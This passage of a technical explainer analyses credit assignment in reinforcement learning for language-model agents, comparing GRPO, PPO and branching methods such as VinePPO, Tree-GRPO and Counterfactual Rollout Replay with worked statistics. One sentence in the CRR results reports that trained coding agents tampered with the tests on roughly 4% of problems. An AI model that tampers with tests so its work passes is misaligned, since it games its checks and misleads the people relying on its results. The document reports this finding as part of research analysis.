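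PPO and GRPO adjust for this by multiplying each signal by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, which here is 1.6 for the narrow query and 0.4 for the broad one. This corrects the average for a single decision. In practice, both methods also cap the ratio's effect, which makes updates more stable but reintroduces some error. The ratio for one action also doesn't account for changes in how the agent acts on later turns. If the agent has since learned to sift long lists of results, estimates from old episodes will be too low for the broad query, because those episodes reflect how the agent used to handle such lists.

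Most large training runs use slightly stale data, generated by an earlier version of the policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes generating 8,192 responses at a time and splitting them into 16 batches, so the policy has already been updated 15 times when it trains on the last batch. It is less clear how much this slows or weakens learning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, a study of small agents in simple environments, reused each set of episodes for one, five or ten updates. Agents with the freshest episodes learned fastest and did better on new tasks, but a single experiment with such small models is weak evidence of how much staleness a large run can tolerate.

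### How many episodes it takes

In the two-query example with b = 0.5, the narrow query gets a signal of +0.5 when the episode succeeds and −0.5 when it fails. Training therefore lowers the query's probability in 40% of the episodes that use it. The signal averages +0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.49, almost five times as large.

To estimate how many episodes are needed to rank the two queries correctly, let n be the number of episodes for each. The difference between their success rates averages 0.2, with a variance of (0.24 + 0.24) / n. In a normal approximation, the narrow query comes out ahead 95% of the time when 0.2 is 1.645 times the standard deviation of this difference, so:

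n = 1.645² × 0.48 / 0.2² ≈ 33

A trainer would need about 33 episodes with each query, all from the same state. For the slot machine whose arms pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the same formula gives about 13,500 pulls of each arm.

GRPO groups are much smaller than this. Li and colleagues used groups of eight for software tasks, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 for reasoning. In a group of eight with four narrow queries and four broad ones, the narrow query has more successes 59% of the time, the same number 23% of the time and fewer 17% of the time. Training can still work, because the model applies what it learns from one task to others and the errors average out over thousands of groups. But this doesn't help with a decision that arises in only one unusual task.

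With a fixed number of episodes, the trainer can therefore choose between larger groups and more tasks. Wang and colleagues trained agents on a box-pushing puzzle with group sizes from 1 to 32, then tested them on a variant of the puzzle and on a different game. Groups of four gave the best results on both, with 25.4% success on the variant compared with 20.2% for groups of 32. They tested on 256 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and another group size could easily be the best.

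### Does noise grow with the number of turns?

Zhang claims that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than with one turn. Zhang argues that the same noisy reward multiplies every action's gradient, so the total variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of turns.

That part is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that each action's signal gets 100 times worse. The noise in one action's signal comes from R, and the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is at most 0.25 however long the episode is. The advantage may shrink, though. In Pan and Schölkopf's decomposition, the contributions of the agent's actions and of the environment are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of R. Since that total is fixed, the average share per turn gets smaller as the number of turns grows.

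Suppose the agent succeeds half the time, chooses between two equally likely actions at each turn, and works in an environment that adds no luck. If all turns matter equally, the typical advantage is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of turns:

| Turns | Typical advantage | Episodes per action for a 95% correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 13 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 134 |

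At 100 turns, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 times worse. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of that factor, so it rises roughly a hundredfold. Under these assumptions, Zhang's figure of 100 is about right for the amount of data needed, but not for the ratio.

Other assumptions give very different answers. If an episode has 100 turns and only the choice between the narrow and broad queries affects the result, the trainer still needs only 33 episodes with each query. The signals for the other 99 turns are pure noise, but they average to zero. Learning is harder when a task needs 100 correct steps in a row and the agent gets each one right 97% of the time. The typical advantage at the first step is then only 4% of the noise, a ratio 25 times smaller than in a task with one turn.

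The number of actions is also a poor guide to how well whole-episode credit will work. Each token is an action too, so a single response may contain tens of thousands of actions, yet whole-episode credit has worked well on long mathematical reasoning.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Search-R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO from a base model, without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and the response followed the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The first version of DeepSeek's report gave the final figure as 71.0%, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The model also began to write longer responses, check its work and try other approaches, although the reward included no term for these behaviours. Each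 episode was one response without tools, so the result is not evidence about agents.

The finished R1 model was trained with both reinforcement learning and imitation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes four training stages. The third fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, including the best of its own responses. In smaller models, imitation worked better than reinforcement learning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports AIME scores of 72.6% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's outputs and 47.0% for one trained by reinforcement learning. Imitation scored higher partly because the stronger model had already done the exploring.

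*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to agents that search. The model could repeatedly reason, query a copy of Wikipedia and read three passages. It earned a reward only if its final answer exactly matched the reference. On seven sets of questions, the best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1%. Models from the same family scored 30.4% with passages retrieved in advance, and 27.6% after reinforcement learning without search. *ReSearch* (2025) developed a similar method at about the same time, also without giving the model examples of reasoning to imitate.

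*Search-R1* leaves the text that the search engine returns during an episode out of the update, because the model did not choose that text and so it is not an action. Jin and colleagues got an average score of 43.1% with the text left out and 34.3% with it included.

GRPO learned faster than PPO in these experiments, but its reward collapsed after many steps, while PPO stayed stable. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) later studied why in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong episodes began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct episode. Training on each of those wrong episodes made a good first search less likely.

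The earlier proof implies that correct episodes, which push the same query up, should balance these pushes, but it covers only the average direction of a very small update. Real updates are larger and change many responses at once. Deng and colleagues applied a single GRPO update to one question at a time and measured how the likelihood of the correct responses to that question changed. Late in training, the correct responses became less likely for more than half of the questions. The researchers argue that the failed responses were so similar to the correct ones that making the failed ones less likely did the same to the correct ones. As the model became less confident in all its responses, the updates grew larger and eventually wrecked it.

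Their remedy adds a penalty, only on the tokens responsible, when an update would make a response less likely. Compared with plain GRPO, it raised average scores by 45% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The remedy still uses only the outcome reward, so these gains suggest that much of the trouble came from unstable updates rather than the lack of separate credit for each turn.

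### The echo trap

Zhang cites another kind of collapse, the "echo trap" of the *RAGEN* study, as evidence that whole-episode credit becomes too noisy for agents. In that study, Wang and colleagues trained agents on four tasks: a one-turn choice between two gambles, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a walk across slippery ice called Frozen Lake, and a simulated online shop. The models had half a billion parameters, except for the shop task, where they had 3 billion. Each batch had 16 episodes for each of eight prompts, and episodes lasted at most five turns.

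On the gambles and Sokoban, agents improved at first and then collapsed, but agents in the shop did not collapse. Early in training, agents reasoned in varied ways about which gamble to take, but later they repeated fixed phrases. The spread of rewards among attempts at the same prompt often narrowed before performance fell. On Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90.

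This only weakly supports Zhang's explanation. The gambles took only one turn, so the difficulty of dividing credit between turns cannot explain that collapse. GRPO was also more stable than PPO on Frozen Lake, where chance affects every move. The narrowing of rewards suggests instead that the agents stopped producing the mix of better and worse episodes that GRPO learns from.

Wang and colleagues tested a remedy based on this idea by training only on the prompts with the most varied rewards. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% of the episodes extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. The benefit was smaller with GRPO.

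*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, sorted prompts by how much their rewards varied and measured two parts of the update. The part from rewards grew steadily with this variation. The other part, from terms that keep the model close to a reference copy and keep its outputs varied, was about the same size for every prompt. When rewards barely differ, these terms dominate and push the model in ways that have little to do with the task.

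The researchers found that reasoning could then become a template, varied in wording but nearly the same for every prompt. A measure of how closely the reasoning depended on the prompt correlated at 0.39 with final performance, while the usual measures of variety had slightly negative correlations. Training on the prompts with more varied rewards improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. With pass-or-fail rewards, this filter drops the tasks that the agent nearly always or nearly never solves. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives those same tasks more weight.

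## Rerunning an episode from a saved point with a different action

Whole-episode credit needs about 33 episodes with each query, all from the same state, to rank the two queries in the running example. A real agent almost never produces that many episodes from one state. By the twentieth turn of a coding task, the files it has edited and the text it has written make up a state that no other episode is likely to reach.

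Branching solves this by returning to the state on purpose. A branch is a continuation that starts from a point inside an episode, often with a different action. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run an episode as usual and save the state at one or more points.
2. Restore a saved state and draw an alternative action there.
3. Let the current policy continue from that action to the end of the task.
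4. Score the new ending with the verifier that scored the original.
5. Turn the difference between the results into credit.

In the film example, the trainer could return to the moment before the agent pasted its whole question into the search tool, have it try a narrower query, and see whether it still found the answer. One rerun is weak evidence, but averaging the results of many reruns gives an estimate of the query's effect.

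### The choices at each step

The trainer first has to decide where to restart. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) restarts from every step of a model's reasoning, which gives each step its own credit but takes a lot of compute. With nine continuations from each turn of a 20-turn episode, the trainer would run 180 continuations, about as much work as 90 full episodes. Li and colleagues' Counterfactual Rollout Replay (CRR), which trains software agents, restarts from at most four turns per episode and gives the other turns whole-episode credit.

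*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma et al., 2025) picks the turns to rerun from at random. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) compares random points with points the model identifies as its first mistake. Random choice is simple, but many reruns will start where the agent's next actions are unlikely to change the result. Targeted choice can avoid this waste, but it can also bias the estimates.

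Methods also differ in how much text they treat as one action. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) describes one method that branches at single uncertain tokens and another that branches at whole reasoning steps. For agents, the turn is a convenient unit because it ends with a complete tool call and its result.

Restoring the state is easy for a model that works without tools, since the trainer only has to feed its earlier text back in. An agent's state also includes files and running programs, so the trainer needs a saved copy of the machine. If the agent was using a live website, the trainer can't return that site to its earlier state.

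The policy is the natural source of alternatives because it proposes actions the agent might really take. But it may propose the original action again, and rerunning that action gives no information about the others, so CRR excludes repeats. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) samples several alternatives, carries out each for one turn, and scores each by how much it raises the probability the model assigns to the known correct answer. It continues only one alternative, usually a high-scoring one, and later gives high-scoring branches less weight to compensate for having favoured them.

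After the alternative action, the current policy should make the remaining choices, because an action's advantage depends on what the agent will usually do next. A stronger model might recover from a bad query when the agent in training could not. Stopping the branch after a few turns saves money, but the verifier then scores unfinished work and misses later repairs and mistakes.

Finally, the trainer can use the branches only to measure the original actions, as VinePPO and CRR do, or can also train on them. Training on the branches gets more use out of the same computation, but it fills the training data with states the trainer chose to revisit. The table compares the main designs. RRPO is the random version of Samanta and colleagues' method, SRPO is the self-chosen version, and Tree-GRPO is Ji and colleagues' method.

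| Method | Restarts from | Continuations per point | Credit | Trains on branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | Every reasoning step | 9 | Change in estimated chance of success | No |
| RRPO | A random step of a failed attempt | 4 | Result compared with the other continuations | Yes |
| SRPO | The step the model judges to be its first error | 4 | Result compared with the other continuations | Yes |
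| Tree-GRPO | Random turns | 1 | Result compared with the same tree and with all trees | Yes |
| CRR | Up to four uncertain turns, with a preference for edits | 1 | Original result minus branch result | No |

### How much one rerun reveals

Suppose the trainer restores the state in the two-query example and continues once after the narrow query and once after the broad one. These are independent branches, meaning that their later random draws are unrelated. The possible results are:

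| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the narrow query succeeds | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| Only the broad query succeeds | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |
| Both succeed or both fail | 48% |

A single pair therefore favours the better query 36% of the time, favours the worse one 16% of the time, and otherwise gives no information about which is better. The trainer still needs about 33 pairs to rank the queries correctly 95% of the time, because a pair of independent branches is two separate episodes that start from the same state. Branching lets the trainer collect those episodes without rerunning the earlier turns, but it doesn't reduce the effect of luck after the query. Coupled branches, which reuse the original episode's later random draws, are meant to reduce that effect too.

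Branching cancels the effect of whatever happened before the branch. Suppose an agent solves a task in 40% of its attempts, but its current attempt now has a 90% chance of success. Whole-episode credit will probably give every remaining action a signal of +0.6, including the useless ones. A rerun from this state will probably succeed too, and the difference between the two outcomes will then be zero.

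Li and colleagues measured the covariance between the results of original episodes and their reruns. They grouped reruns by task, by how far into the episode they started, and by the agent's first few actions. The average covariance within these groups rose from 0.044 early in training to 0.128 at the end; the maximum for pass-or-fail results is 0.25. Two independent continuations from the same state have almost no covariance, so these figures mostly reflect differences between the states in each group. The researchers point out that positive covariance alone doesn't guarantee a less noisy signal than GRPO's, because a single rerun is a much noisier baseline than GRPO's group average.

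### Leaving out the original action

When CRR rules out repeats, it changes the quantity that the reruns estimate. Let p be the probability of the original action a, and let Q(others) be the average of Q over the other actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them. V is the average over all actions, so:

V = p × Q(a) + (1 − p) × Q(others)

Solving for Q(others) and subtracting it from Q(a) gives:

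Q(a) − Q(others) = (Q(a) − V) / (1 − p) = A / (1 − p)

In the two-query example, the narrow query has an advantage of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5, so the reruns estimate 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, twice the advantage. This is the gap between the two queries (0.6 − 0.4). Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method would estimate the ordinary advantage only if the alternative could repeat the original action.

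The extra factor doubles the average update without changing its direction when there are two possible actions, but with three or more it weights some actions too heavily relative to others. An action the policy takes 80% of the time is credited with five times its advantage, while one it takes 10% of the time is credited with 1.1 times. The trainer can correct for this by multiplying the difference by 1 − p, since the model already supplies the action's probability p.

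The correction is exact only at temperature 1, where alternatives follow the policy's own probabilities. CRR samples original actions at a temperature of 0.6 and alternatives at 0.7, so the correction is approximate. The error is probably small for most edits, because an action in CRR is a complete tool call and each of the many possible edits has a low probability. It matters more for short commands with few plausible versions. CRR also skips turns where the agent is nearly certain what to do, which excludes the worst cases.

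### Estimating the value of every step

VinePPO doesn't need to choose an alternative action. For each state in the original response, the trainer samples K continuations from the current policy and averages their results:

estimated V(s) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

The credit for the step that leads from s to the next state s′ is:

credit = r + estimated V(s′) − estimated V(s)

Here r is the reward at that step, which is zero until the response ends. If three of nine continuations from just before a step solve the problem, and all nine from just after it do, the step gets +0.67. If every continuation from then on succeeds, the later steps get zero. Whole-episode credit would reward every step equally. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in their models' solutions to math problems had little or no effect on the chance of success.

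Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the credits for an episode add up to R − V, where V is the value at the start. VinePPO divides this total among the steps, while whole-episode credit gives the full total to every step.

The estimates are noisiest when success and failure are equally likely. In the two-query example, V is 0.5 before the narrow query and 0.6 after it. With nine continuations from each state, the query's credit averages +0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.23, compared with 0.49 for whole-episode credit. The noise disappears when all continuations succeed or all fail, so VinePPO helps most by giving no credit to steps taken after the outcome is certain.

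The formula assumes that the current state and the action fully determine the next state, which may not be true for an agent. After a search, the next state includes whatever the search engine returned. If the same query can return different results, the change in V reflects both the effect of the query and random variation in the results. The average over many searches is still correct, but each credit is noisier.

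The experiments used two open models, with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on school-level word problems and harder competition problems. Every method trained on 64 responses per question, and VinePPO generated its extra continuations in addition to these. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and an iterated form of success imitation for both models on both sets of problems. Each round of VinePPO training took up to five times as long as a round of PPO for the small model and up to twice as long for the large one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the small model and two-thirds for the large one.

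In tests on the small model, accuracy improved as the number of continuations increased from one to three to nine. More continuations also shortened the total training time, although each round took longer.

PPO already assigns credit to individual steps by using a critic, so Kazemnejad and colleagues investigated why it did worse. They ran 256 continuations from each of many intermediate states to get nearly exact values, then compared these with the critic's predictions. For the 7-billion-parameter model on the harder problems, the share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to 65% over training. VinePPO's estimates, each an average of nine pass-or-fail results, were that close 70% to 90% of the time. Such an average can't fall within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, so this high figure suggests that the outcome was already nearly certain from most states.

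The researchers also sampled five next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic ranked the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than chance. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, where the text was less likely to resemble anything in its training data.

This critic was well trained by the usual measure, since its predictions accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in results. A critic can do well on that measure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, but that does not help it choose between two next steps on the same problem. The finding covers only one kind of critic, on mathematics problems without tools, so it supports testing critics on choices within the same state rather than rejecting them all.

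### Restarting from failed attempts

Samanta and colleagues focus their reruns on failed attempts. For each problem, the trainer samples responses until one is wrong, returns to a point inside it, and samples several new continuations. It then uses GRPO's formula to compare the continuations with one another, and leaves the text they share out of the update.

Rerunning from a saved point gives the same credit to every step after the restart, even if the model writes ten more. This reduces the number of steps that share credit but doesn't separate the effect of the first new step from the effects of later ones.

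RRPO picks the restart point at random. SRPO prompts the model with its own failed attempt, divided into numbered steps, to give the number of the first wrong step. The trainer then restarts just before that step.

Samanta and colleagues support the targeted version with a theorem about an idealised training method. They call a state improvable if some action there has an advantage above a chosen threshold. When few states are improvable, most random restarts begin from states that are not. Restarting only from improvable states would multiply the number of samples needed by the square of their share. If one state in ten is improvable, training would need a hundredth as many samples, and the guaranteed gain from each round would be larger by a factor on the order of ten. However, the theorem covers only one round of training and assumes that improvable states are identified perfectly, whereas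 a model looking for its own mistakes is much less reliable.

The researchers trained two models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and tested them on ten sets of questions in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. Each method had a budget of about eight responses per problem, which RRPO and SRPO split into four fresh attempts and four continuations. SRPO scored best on seven of the ten sets with the larger model and six with the smaller one. RRPO did about as well as GRPO, which suggests that restarting helps little unless the trainer picks a good place to restart from.

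The results are less clear than these counts suggest. On olympiad problems like those in training, the larger model scored 25.5% after SRPO and 26.0% without further training. Its largest gains came in other subjects, where results varied widely between runs. In physics, it averaged 45.5% with SRPO, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three runs. Since the model didn't improve at mathematics, it is hard to attribute its gains in other subjects to better credit assignment on mathematics problems.

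On a set of 383 programming problems, SRPO learned two to three times as fast as GRPO and RRPO and reached a higher pass rate. The researchers trained and tested the model on the same problems, holding back some test cases for each, so this experiment measured how fast the model learned those problems, not how well it would do on new ones.

They also asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to find the first mistake in each failed program attempt. In about half the cases, SRPO had restarted at or before that mistake, and at least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of them. In the other half, SRPO had kept the mistake in the shared text, and at least one continuation succeeded in 16.3%. Keeping a mistake probably makes recovery harder, but this comparison shows only an association, because a model may find its mistakes more easily on easier problems, where it would also recover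 more often.

### Sharing the early turns

For agents, branching can also make episodes cheaper. In Tree-GRPO, the trainer starts M ordinary episodes for each task and treats each one as the trunk of a tree. It then picks N random turns in every tree, continues once from each, and repeats this L times. The total number of episodes is:

M × (L × N + 1)

If B is the cost of a full episode and a branch starts halfway through on average, the expected cost is:

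M × B + M × L × N × B / 2

Ji and colleagues omit the M from the second term of their formula, but their procedure adds N branches to each of the M trees. With two trees, one round and two branches per tree, the trainer gets six episodes from the budget needed for four, which fits the paper's figure of about 1.5 times as many. Adding more branches to fewer trees further reduces the budget needed per episode, but the episodes then have more in common and the agent explores less.

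Tree-GRPO applies GRPO's formula to each episode twice, once to compare its result with the other episodes in the same tree and once to compare it with all the episodes for the task, and adds the two numbers. The formula scores whole episodes, so every turn in an episode gets the same total.

Turns in the same episode can get different credit because branches share their early turns. Suppose the original episode in a tree fails, and two branches that start after its third turn both succeed. The within-tree signals are −1.41 for the original and +0.71 for each branch. The first three turns belong to all three episodes, so if the episodes have equal lengths, the signals for those turns sum to zero. Those turns then get credit only from the comparison between trees, which works like ordinary GRPO. Later turns keep the signal of their own episode.

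Ji and colleagues also connect the within-tree update to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. If a branching point leads to just one winning and one losing continuation, the within-tree update pushes the model in the same direction as DPO would at that point, and differs only in strength. The within-tree update is strongest when the two continuations are equally likely.

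They tested the method with search agents on eleven sets of questions, using models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and report that it did better than training on separate episodes. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it did so on a quarter of the budget. These comparisons don't separate two possible benefits of the method, which gets more episodes from a given budget and also assigns credit to smaller parts of each episode. The extra episodes may be why random branching helped here but made little difference in RRPO, where each method had about the same number of responses.

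### Counterfactual Rollout Replay

CRR comes closest to the basic procedure. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to fix a reported bug in a software project. It had at most 50 turns, in which it could read and edit files, run commands and tests, and submit its work. The reward was 1 if the final code passed the held-out tests and 0 otherwise.

For each task, the trainer ran eight episodes and chose up to four turns in each. It considered only turns where the model was fairly uncertain what to do, as measured by the entropy of its tool call, and ranked them by this score:

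score = entropy × (1 + 0.6 × type)

The type value is 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for running a specific test, 0.75 for a shell command and 1 for an edit. An edit therefore scores 1.6 times as much as reading a file at the same entropy.

At each chosen turn, the trainer restored the project, sampled a different action, and let the current policy finish the task. The original action's credit was its episode's result minus the rerun's result, so it was always +1, 0 or −1. The other turns kept their whole-episode credit. In one case, an agent fixed the right function but made a typo in an error message, and the tests failed. A rerun from that turn wrote the message correctly and passed, so the original edit got a credit of −1. A single rerun could mislead, since the agent might have noticed the typo later.

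In a summary of 20,000 reruns, the original episode had succeeded in 95% of cases where a valid alternative led to success, and in 40% of cases where a valid alternative led to failure. Across all the reruns, including those that began with an invalid command, the original did better by 0.18 on average. If the alternatives were as good as the original actions, this average would be close to zero.

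The ban on repeats may explain some of the gap, because the original action is often the policy's most probable one. But any flaw that put the reruns at a disadvantage, such as an imperfectly restored file, would also produce a gap. Training would then reward whatever the agent originally did at the chosen turns, which are disproportionately edits.

### Results at equal cost

Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,472 tasks and compared CRR with GRPO on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The results come from one group's preprint. The trained agents share a starting model and tools, so the scores are useful for comparing methods, but only within the study, and they don't indicate what the best current agents can do.

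After 24,000 episodes, CRR solved 41.7% of the problems and GRPO solved 36.4%. CRR also gained about five points on two other sets of software problems. But the episode count leaves out CRR's reruns, so the comparison favours CRR. Including the reruns, CRR used 321 H100 hours and GRPO used 188.

The researchers therefore let GRPO continue until both methods had trained for the same time on the same eight processors. The table shows the average of three runs.

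| Hours of training | GRPO | CRR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 37.2% |
| 20 | 36.1% | 40.1% |
| 30 | 36.5% | 40.9% |
| 40 | 36.7% | 41.7% |

By the end of training, CRR was five points ahead of GRPO, though it had trained on only 24,000 episodes to GRPO's 37,824. GRPO gained only 0.6 points in the second half of its training, so longer training alone was unlikely to close the gap. A different learning rate or larger groups might have helped GRPO more than extra training.

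CRR might have helped only because its reruns found better solutions to learn from. To test this, the researchers built a control called Search-Select, which made the same number of reruns per episode. If a rerun succeeded where the original had failed, the trainer replaced the original with it before applying ordinary GRPO. GRPO solved an average of 33.3%, Search-Select 34.4% and CRR 36.2% over three runs, with 48 hours of processor time for each method. Finding better episodes therefore explains at most some of the benefit, and using the reruns to assign credit worked better than using them to select episodes.

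Adding a model that scores intermediate steps against a rubric raised CRR's result to 44.9%, and also adding a search for better episodes raised it to 45.6%. However, agents tampered with the tests at similar rates after CRR and GRPO, on about 3.9% and 4.3% of problems respectively.

### How many reruns, and at what price

Most of CRR's benefit came from the first few reruns. One rerun per episode raised the score by 2.2 points, four raised it by 5.3, and sixteen raised it by 5.6. With four reruns per episode, the score was 36.2% when they were spread over four turns, 35.8% with two at each of two turns, and 35.0% with all four at one turn. These three percentages come from single runs with the smaller budget. Scores in the main experiments varied by 0.6 to 0.8 points between runs, so only the difference between 36.2% and 35.0% is likely to be real.

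The choice of turns also seems to have mattered, since ranking them by both entropy and type gave better results than ranking by either alone. In a separate analysis of 300 episodes, 28% of the turns chosen this way were among the tenth whose reruns differed most from the original, compared with 10% of turns chosen at random.

The time reruns take depends heavily on how fast the trainer can restore a state. In one profiled batch of 64 episodes, saving and restoring the projects took 36 seconds, continuing the episodes took 28, and running their tests took 6. The researchers then calculated the effect of slower saving, restoring and replaying, and trained new agents with correspondingly fewer episodes. Each agent had 48 hours of processor time.

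| Cost of reruns | Episodes completed with CRR | CRR | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | about 6,000 | 36.2% | 33.4% |
| Twice as high | about 4,312 | 34.8% | 33.4% |
| Four times as high | about 2,760 | 33.2% | 33.4% |

At four times the measured overhead, CRR no longer had an advantage. Each figure again comes from a single run, so the break-even point is uncertain, and the 1.4-point lead at twice the overhead could be partly due to chance. Many agents work in environments that are slower to copy than a small software project, and for them the overhead of CRR could easily outweigh its benefit.

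## Choosing which decisions to rerun and holding luck constant

A trainer who can do only a few reruns needs to learn as much as possible from each one. It helps to branch at decisions that are likely to affect the result and to remove some of the random differences between the original episode and its rerun.

### Most decisions barely matter

If every action the agent might take in a state leads to the same result, a rerun from that state gives the trainer no reason to prefer one action over another. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in search agents. It defines the criticality of a state as the standard deviation of the final reward when the agent samples its action there as usual and afterwards always picks its most probable next token.

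They tested 294 states from 70 questions. In more than half, resampling the action had almost no effect on the reward. In about 10%, criticality was above 0.4, which for a pass-or-fail reward means that between 20% and 80% of the sampled actions led to success. States where the agent was about to search or open a page were more critical than states where it was about to summarise a page or answer. The first few states also tended to matter more than later ones.

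Always picking the most probable token removes randomness from the model's later choices, but it also changes the quantity being measured. In the two-query example, the chances of success are 0.6 and 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under the CARL definition, each query would lead to one fixed result, so the state's criticality would be 0.5 if only one query succeeded and 0 if both succeeded or both failed. The finding that few states matter therefore applies to agents that stop sampling after the branch, but agents in training keep sampling.

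Measuring criticality directly would require the reruns that the trainer wants to avoid, so CARL uses entropy as a substitute. To estimate entropy, the trainer samples several actions in each state and averages their improbability per token. Entropy was higher in the critical states, though with a lot of overlap. The reported effect size implies that a random critical state had higher entropy than a random uncritical one about 71% of the time.

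CARL then adds branches one at a time, always in the state with the fewest branches relative to its entropy. It estimates a state's value as the average result of its branches and, as in VinePPO, credits an action with the change in estimated value. If a state has only one branch, the trainer leaves its action out of the update.

Shen and colleagues describe this credit as unbiased, but the average for a state includes the result of the action being evaluated. The expected credit is therefore half the advantage with two branches and two-thirds with three. This doesn't change the direction of the update in any one state, but it gives more weight to states with more branches.

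With a 4-billion-parameter model and a limit of 32 actions per episode, CARL averaged 59.2 on seven sets of questions and GRPO averaged 57.4, where the score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. For each question, CARL generated 141 actions and trained on 32 of them, while GRPO generated 115 and trained on all of them. With a limit of 10 actions, branching at random states instead of uncertain ones lowered CARL's score from 58.4 to 56.2, slightly below GRPO's 57.0.

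Entropy is an imperfect guide because a model can be unsure how to word a query even when the wording won't affect the result. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIPO*, studied a related measure, surprisal, which is how improbable the agent's chosen action was. Its correlation with how much the branches' results differed was between −0.05 and 0.11. Surprisal is noisier than an average over several sampled actions, so this doesn't refute the CARL result, but a trainer who relied on surprisal would do little better than choosing at random.

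Neither measure detects confident mistakes. For example, an agent that issues the same bad query 99% of the time has low entropy in that state. Branching there would seldom help anyway, because the agent would rarely propose a better query.

### Choosing reruns after seeing the results

A trainer might also use the original result to decide where to branch, for instance by rerunning failures more often than successes, but this can bias the credit assigned to each decision.

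Suppose a coding agent in some state either edits a file or reads another one, and succeeds half the time after either action, so both actions have an advantage of zero. The trainer reruns 80% of the edits that ended in failure but only 20% of everything else. Each rerun decision gets a credit equal to the original result minus the rerun's result. Because reruns also succeed half the time, this credit averages +0.5 when the original succeeded and −0.5 when it failed. Decisions without a rerun get a credit of zero.

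| Original action and result | Share of that action's episodes | Chance of a rerun | Average difference | Contribution to credit | Contribution after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, success | 50% | 20% | +0.5 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| Edit, failure | 50% | 80% | −0.5 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| Read, success | 50% | 20% | +0.5 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| Read, failure | 50% | 20% | −0.5 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

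Without weighting, edits get an average credit of −0.15 and reads get zero, so training makes the agent edit less often for no good reason.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. If q is the chance that the trainer reruns a decision, then:

credit = (original result − rerun result) / q for a decision with a rerun, and 0 otherwise

A rerun that had a 20% chance of happening counts five times, which makes up for similar decisions the trainer skipped. Each difference enters the average with probability q and has weight 1/q, so q cancels out. In the example, both actions now get an average credit of zero.

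The correction works only if every decision has some chance of a rerun, so it can't correct for a rule that reruns only the highest-scoring decisions. The trainer must also set q before seeing how the rerun ends. A small q makes the credit noisy. At q = 0.05, a single rerun gives a credit of +20, 0 or −20.

### When the original action was an unusual one

Tree methods cause a less obvious kind of selection when they branch where surprisal is high and keep the original action alongside the new ones. The trainer picked the original action because it was unusual, but sampled the new ones in the ordinary way. Fu and colleagues found that the original actions had lower values than new actions from the same state, by an average of 0.076 standard deviations of a task's results (95% interval 0.056 to 0.096). Two new actions from the same state differed by only 0.001 on average.

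This gap may be part of the advantage that training should learn, since unusual actions may really be worse. The clearer problem is the estimated value of the state. Suppose the agent's usual action, which it takes 90% of the time, succeeds 60% of the time, and a rare action succeeds 20% of the time. The state's value is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. If the trainer branches from the state only when the agent has taken the rare action, and averages that action's result with one new branch, the expected estimate is (0.2 + 0.56) / 2 = 0.38. The rare action should get low credit, but this estimate would also wrongly lower the credit of the earlier action that led to the state.

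SIPO estimates from the previous batch how strongly results depend on the selection score, then adjusts the value of each original branch according to its rank. It does this instead of using inverse-probability weights. The adjustment relies on a simplified statistical model, which predicted a raw-reward gap of 0.105 when the measured gap was 0.078. The adjustment may also remove some of the penalty that unusual actions should receive. A trainer could avoid both problems by estimating the state's value from the new branches alone.

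Adding the adjustment to SIPO's other two changes raised accuracy on multi-step questions from 44.8% to 46.6%, but the adjustment alone raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. These figures are weak evidence that the adjustment helps, because they come from single training runs and the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best test score for each run.

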